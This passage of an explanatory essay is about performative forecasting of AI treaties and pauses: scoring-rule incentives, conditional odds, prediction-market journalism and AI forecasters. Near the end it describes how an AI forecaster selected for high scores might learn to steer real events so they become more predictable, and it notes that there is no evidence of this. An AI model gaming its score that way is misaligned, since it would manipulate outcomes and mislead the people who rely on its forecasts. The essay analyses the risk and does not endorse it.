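A good forecast also accounts for the work people will probably do. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of the footballer Mohamed Salah, who keeps trying to score even when forecasters expect Liverpool to win. They expect a win partly because they expect him to try. Similarly, a forecast of a 40% chance of a treaty by 2040 is based partly on the campaigning that forecasters expect, so a campaigner who reads it and relaxes has misunderstood it.

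Publishing a forecast can make it wrong if people react strongly to it. In the earlier example, four of the ten groups would campaign without a forecast, giving the treaty a 28% chance, but all ten would campaign if the published odds were at least 20%. Publishing 28% would therefore bring in the other six groups and raise the true chance to 64%.

The forecaster could instead publish a fixed point, a number that is still correct after people react to it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Caspar Oesterheld and three colleagues, adopts this as its standard of honesty, because readers cannot base decisions on a number that may be far from the true chance. But with the ten groups there are two fixed points, 4% and 64%, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. The forecaster also has to know how people will react to the forecast, and nobody has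 measured that for an AI treaty.

### How accuracy scores can reward pessimism

Forecasting sites often grade users with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, the squared-error penalty used earlier. Under such a rule, honest reporting earns the best expected score as long as the forecast does not affect the event. Oesterheld and his colleagues studied what happens when it does.

For a correct forecast p, the earlier formula for the expected penalty simplifies to p(1 − p), which gives 0.038 for 4% and 0.230 for 64%. A forecaster who can make either forecast correct therefore has a strong incentive to publish the pessimistic one, although both are equally honest. The penalty shrinks as a correct forecast approaches 0% or 100%, so the incentive would favour optimism if the two correct forecasts were 40% and 97%. Most published odds for AI pauses and treaties are low, and in that range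 the more predictable outcome is that nothing happens.

Oesterheld and his colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. In their example, any of three forecasts, 10%, 60% or 90%, would be correct if published. The expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the scoring gives the AI a reason to avoid 60% but no reason to prefer a safe bank to a failing one. For any yes-or-no question with several correct forecasts, a strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to either the highest or the lowest.

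When a forecast affects the outcome, an incorrect forecast can score better than the only correct one, and at low odds the error can be large relative to the true chance. Suppose the correct forecast for a treaty is 10%, and each ten-point change in the published odds moves the true chance by one point in the same direction. Publishing 10% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.090. Publishing 5% lowers the true chance to 9.5% and the penalty to 0.088, the lowest possible. The best-scoring forecast is therefore about half the true chance, even though the forecast has little influence. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the best-scoring forecast would be about 8%.

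Better scoring rules can help only to a limited extent. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and his colleagues show how to design a rule that makes the error as small as desired, provided there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. But such a rule might have to pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more outcomes, such as a treaty before 2030, in the 2030s, or later if at all, no proper rule can always keep the error that small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

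Another approach is to make forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that two or more forecasters have no incentive to influence a decision if one can gain points only when another loses them. A forecaster who makes a treaty easier to predict makes it easier for rivals too, and so gains no advantage. AI models trained this way in a toy environment did not learn to steer events. The proof concerns forecasters who advise a single decision maker, so it applies better to a government deciding whether to open talks than to a website with thousands of readers.

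### One influential forecaster or a crowd

A forecaster can gain from steering an event only if they can strongly influence the published number. On a site that averaged 85 equally weighted forecasts, with the same weak public reaction as in the 10% example, the Brier score would reward each user for misreporting by at most 0.06 percentage points. Metaculus publishes a median instead, and one user can barely move that either.

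The temptation is greater when a market has three traders, when one trader supplies most of the money, or when many readers rely on one source, such as a famous newsletter, a government estimate or a popular AI system.

Crowd forecasting removes the temptation to choose a convenient number, but the published number can still affect the event. If a site shows 4% and the ten groups have given up, every user who enters 4% is right. The forecast can then stay at 4% for years, even though 64% would also have been correct if the site had shown it.

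### Different odds for different levels of effort

A forecaster can publish both 4% and 64% as conditional forecasts instead of choosing between them. The treaty has a 4% chance if nobody campaigns and a 64% chance if all ten groups do. Both forecasts remain correct whatever the groups decide.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses Covid-19 to show how a forecast can affect its own accuracy. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. If the forecast is high, officials prevent the infections, and if it is low, the infections happen, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures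 for several levels of pollution.

The method works only if the condition captures every way the forecast could affect the event. Conditioning on the number of groups campaigning is not enough if a high forecast also makes officials more willing to negotiate, or leads AI companies to lobby against the treaty. A condition such as "if both governments open formal talks" captures more of these effects, but a small campaign learns less from it about what its own work would achieve. In the extreme case, a forecast conditional on both governments signing the treaty would be 100% and give no useful information.

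A conditional forecast can also mislead people about cause and effect. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that a party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory doesn't show that voting for it caused the damage. Similarly, groups may campaign hardest when a treaty is already likely. Treaties could then be much more common in years of heavy campaigning even if the campaigns achieved nothing. A forecaster can reduce this problem by holding other conditions fixed, such as whether the two governments are already talking, but ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations to consider.

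Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because only one of the conditions comes true. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives the treaty a 4% chance if nobody campaigns, but says 5% if all ten groups campaign, when the true chance is 64%. The groups see little point in campaigning, so nobody tests the false forecast, and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.038. If the forecaster had honestly said 64%, the groups might have campaigned, which would have raised the expected penalty to 0.230.

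Boeken and his colleagues prove that ordinary proper rules can fail in this way, and offer two remedies. One ties part of the forecaster's reward to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. This would suit a foundation's adviser better than a public website, whose readers want opposite outcomes. The other estimates how far the forecast was from the true probability. For squared error, this requires at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, but a question about whether there will be a US–China treaty by 2030 will have only one.

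Despite these problems, conditional odds are the most useful option when a forecast has a large effect. Campaigners can use them to see what their effort might achieve, which they can't see from a single number. Conditional odds can also explain disagreements, since a forecaster who says 5% and one who says 50% may disagree only about how hard governments will try.

### Keeping the forecast private

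A secret forecast cannot discourage campaigners or make them complacent. A site could record its users' forecasts and release them only after the deadline, so people could still check their accuracy. Withholding forecasts might make sense in the last days of a negotiation, when a sudden fall in the odds could give a nervous government an excuse to leave.

For most questions, keeping forecasts secret would do more harm than good. The forecasters and their friends would have information that volunteers and small donors lacked. Foundations would still have to guess the treaty's chances when deciding what to fund, probably less accurately. Other sites would continue to publish their odds, and people can now buy forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked an AI service for the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes,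 cost $8 and put the chance at 7%.

According to Boeken and his colleagues, some Covid-19 forecasters chose a milder form of restraint and predicted only a short time ahead, so that new public health measures would have little effect on the numbers. Forecasts of whether two governments will sign a treaty next month have a similar advantage, but they are little help to a foundation planning its grants for the next five years.

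### Shading the odds to help a cause

A forecaster who wants a treaty might publish 8% instead of 4% to keep campaigners hopeful. If campaigners reacted like players in the voting game run by Westwood and colleagues, this would increase participation by about 0.7 percentage points. If ten groups could each add six points to the treaty's chances by participating, the treaty would become about 0.4 points more likely. That is a generous assumption, but even a much smaller gain could matter if the treaty might prevent human extinction. Accuracy scoring would hardly discourage the lie, since publishing 8% when the true chance is 4% adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier penalty.

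*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists face a similar temptation. Their popular warnings are often more alarming than their papers. The essay attributes this to their fear that forecasts that assume strong climate policy will reduce the public worry that produces the policy.

Shading a forecast works only while readers trust the forecaster. If readers learn that a treaty's supporters publish double the odds they believe, they will halve every number that supporters publish. They will then take an honest supporter's 8% to mean 4%, and that supporter will have to exaggerate to be understood. Officials would also lose useful information, because they need to know how likely a treaty is when deciding how much to spend on inspection technology.

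Opponents can also deliberately lower their forecasts. If twenty supporters enter 50% on a forecasting site and twenty opponents enter 0%, the median may hardly change. If supporters outnumber opponents, the median rises, but the increase reflects which side recruited more users.

The forecaster may not know whether a higher number would encourage campaigners or make them complacent. Inflating the odds might also persuade a group to run a campaign when it would do more harm than good. In the earlier calculation based on Carl Shulman's warning about unilateral slowdowns, a campaign was harmful on balance when a treaty had a 4% chance but worthwhile at 64%.

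If forecasts of 4% and 64% would each be correct once published, a forecaster can honestly publish 64%. Oesterheld and his colleagues agree that a forecaster should ideally choose the one that leads to the better outcome. But nobody has shown that an AI treaty has two such forecasts. If the true chance would stay at 4%, a forecaster who publishes 64% in the hope of making it true is wrong by 60 percentage points. Publishing the two conditional forecasts gives campaigners the same encouragement without that risk.

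### Which questions need special treatment?

A forecasting site could test whether a governance question is reflexive by asking several experienced forecasters to estimate the event's probability under three assumptions: that nobody publishes a forecast, that a widely read site publishes 5%, and that it publishes 50%. If the three estimates are close, the site can treat the question like any other. The first estimate is necessary because publishing a forecast might affect the event even if the exact number does not.

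A natural way to judge the size of these differences is to compare them with how much forecasters already disagree. On the Metaculus question about company pauses before 2026, the middle half of forecasts in mid-2025 ran from 1% to 5%. The results of the voting game imply that raising published odds from 5% to 50% would increase participation by nearly eight points. If each of the ten groups adds six points to a treaty's chances by participating, the treaty becomes almost five points more likely. That is more than the four-point range among forecasters, and enough to justify special treatment. If each group adds only a tenth of a point, the effect is less than 0.1 points and the site can ignore it.

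Forecasters would be guessing at these effects, so the site should also ask who is likely to read the forecast and what those people can do. Kalshi's barely traded contract on company pauses is unlikely to influence any executive. An official estimate of whether China would honour a pause is more likely to be reflexive, because it might lead the US president to refuse to sign.

### What to show beside the number

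To keep readers from treating a small chance as zero, a site could write "about 1 in 25; unlikely but possible" next to a 4% forecast. It should use the same words for every 4% forecast, including those for disasters. If it added encouraging words only to treaty forecasts, it would be slanting them even without changing the numbers.

The site could also show how much effort forecasters assume. Suppose they assign the following chances to none, four or all of the ten groups campaigning.

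| Groups campaigning | Chance of this level of effort | Chance of a treaty at this level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4% |
| Four | 30% | 28% |
| Ten | 20% | 64% |

The overall forecast is 0.5 × 4% + 0.3 × 28% + 0.2 × 64%, or about 23%. More than half of that comes from the possibility that all ten groups campaign. A supporter who saw only the 23% might stay at home without realising how much the forecast depended on people like them. If people reacted to the table, the middle column would still change and the 23% could become out of date, but the treaty's chance at each level of effort would stay the same.

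### What exchanges and newsrooms do

Metaculus' main treaty question gives a single probability for each deadline, without showing how much advocacy or government effort it assumes. Kalshi and Polymarket have concentrated on preventing cheating. Vincent reports in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* that in March 2026 they announced bans on trading with confidential information and on political candidates betting on their own races, along with new tools for monitoring transactions. These measures don't address honest prices that change the events they predict. It is unconfirmed whether any of the three sites has a separate policy for reflexive questions.

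Many news organisations now display market odds. Vincent lists CNN, CNBC and the Associated Press among Kalshi's partners, and Dow Jones among Polymarket's. He says the exchanges pay for this exposure, though the terms are opaque. Some critics oppose all such deals, including Reiss (2026) in *We Need to Kick Prediction Market Betting Out of Journalism*.

The best-documented newsroom rules cover journalists' own bets. ProPublica forbids its staff to bet on news events. It reports that The New York Times, whose articles could settle Kalshi's contract on AI pauses, has the same rule. Bettors may also pressure reporters. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel received death threats after reporting that an Iranian missile had hit open ground. Vincent says that people had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract about the strike, and that some of them would lose unless Fabian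 changed his story.

Besides rules about staff betting, editors need a way to decide which odds are worth publishing. *When Predictions Become News* recommends that newsrooms set a liquidity floor and ignore any market too thin to be reliable. *Don't just put the chart on the screen* (2026), whose author trades on Kalshi, suggests measuring, every hour for a day, how much money is available within five cents of the current price. The post also recommends that journalists report the trading volume, explain unusual terms and link to the contract. It criticises a Wall Street Journal article for showing Polymarket charts on possible US airstrikes without any trading figures. One of the contracts, on a strike against Colombia, had attracted only about $136,000 in total.

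*When Predictions Become News* also recommends that exchanges supply television with average prices instead of the latest trade. Suppose someone pushes an AI pause contract from 5 to 20 cents and other traders reverse the change an hour later. The 24-hour average would be 5.6 cents, so viewers would hardly notice. But Rasooly and Rozzi found that changes in small markets can last for weeks, and a daily average would do little to reduce those. Weighting the price by trading volume could also fail, because a manipulator may do most of the trading. In the earlier example, a campaign paid an average of 11 cents per contract to raise the price to 20 cents. If nobody else traded that day, the volume-weighted price would be 11 cents, more than double the original 5 cents.

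For AI contracts, a liquidity floor would therefore help more than an average. It would exclude most of the small contracts on company pauses and treaties, but editors could still report Metaculus' odds along with the number of forecasters. They should be cautious even about large markets if one or two people will decide the outcome. Vincent cites markets in 2005 that rated John Roberts unlikely to be appointed to the US Supreme Court. Traders could not combine scattered clues about the decision because a few people held nearly all the relevant information, and a chief executive's decision to pause training is similar.

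### When many people ask the same AI

AI forecasters reached rough parity with the best humans in 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In a Metaculus tournament from January to April, professional forecasters, who had been far ahead of the best bots a year earlier, finished only slightly ahead, by a margin that could easily have been chance.

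Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute's human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the Institute also acknowledges that the old baseline is a problem.

AI forecasters could give thousands of people the same forecast at once. Human forecasters' mistakes partly cancel out because they differ somewhat, but copies of one AI mostly make the same mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than one copy alone (70.2%).

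Switching to a different company's model may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of Yes. They are well behind the current ones and did much worse than Metaculus' human crowd, so today's best systems may share fewer errors. But it's still easy to find forecasts that agree. A second AI service gave Alexander 8.8% for his question about respiratory infections, close to the first service's 7%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, though these three forecasts may have agreed only because they were all right.

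Spiro also looked for signs that AI forecasts had influenced people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Metaculus users moved towards the models' answers, but no more than new evidence about the true outcome would explain. The test was weak because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before the launch with those from about two months after, when few users could have been relying on AI.

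The next steps are inference. Alexander thinks it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously but easy to persuade effective altruists, who fund much of the work on AI safety. If ten foundations asked the same AI how likely a treaty was and all received 4%, they might mistake ten copies of one opinion for a consensus. All ten might then withdraw their funding in the same month, whereas foundations with separate human advisers would probably have disagreed. Nobody has observed this.

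A manipulated price could also spread through AI forecasts. Good Judgment points out that when GPT-4.5 was given prediction market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. If a campaign spent $172 to move the price in a thin market, a newer system that relied as heavily on that market could repeat the manipulated price to everyone who asked about an AI pause, and readers would not see where the number came from.

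An AI used by millions would have influence that an ordinary Metaculus user lacks, so the scoring problem would apply to it. Oesterheld and his colleagues explain that such a system's training determines whether it learns to steer events. If each update only moves its forecasts closer to the outcomes that occurred, it should tend towards correct forecasts. If developers test many versions on live questions and keep those with the best total scores, they may select one that makes events more predictable. There is no evidence that any current forecaster does this.

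AI forecasters could also make conditional odds much easier to produce, because a machine can work through hundreds of combinations of campaigning, government effort and company behaviour. But according to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones, and experts believe they still trail the best humans. The Institute is testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

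Forecasts about AI have been unusually poor. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and AI has since solved one. Someone who asks an AI about a treaty should therefore expect larger errors than the AI's overall forecasting record suggests, especially if the answer depends on how quickly AI improves.
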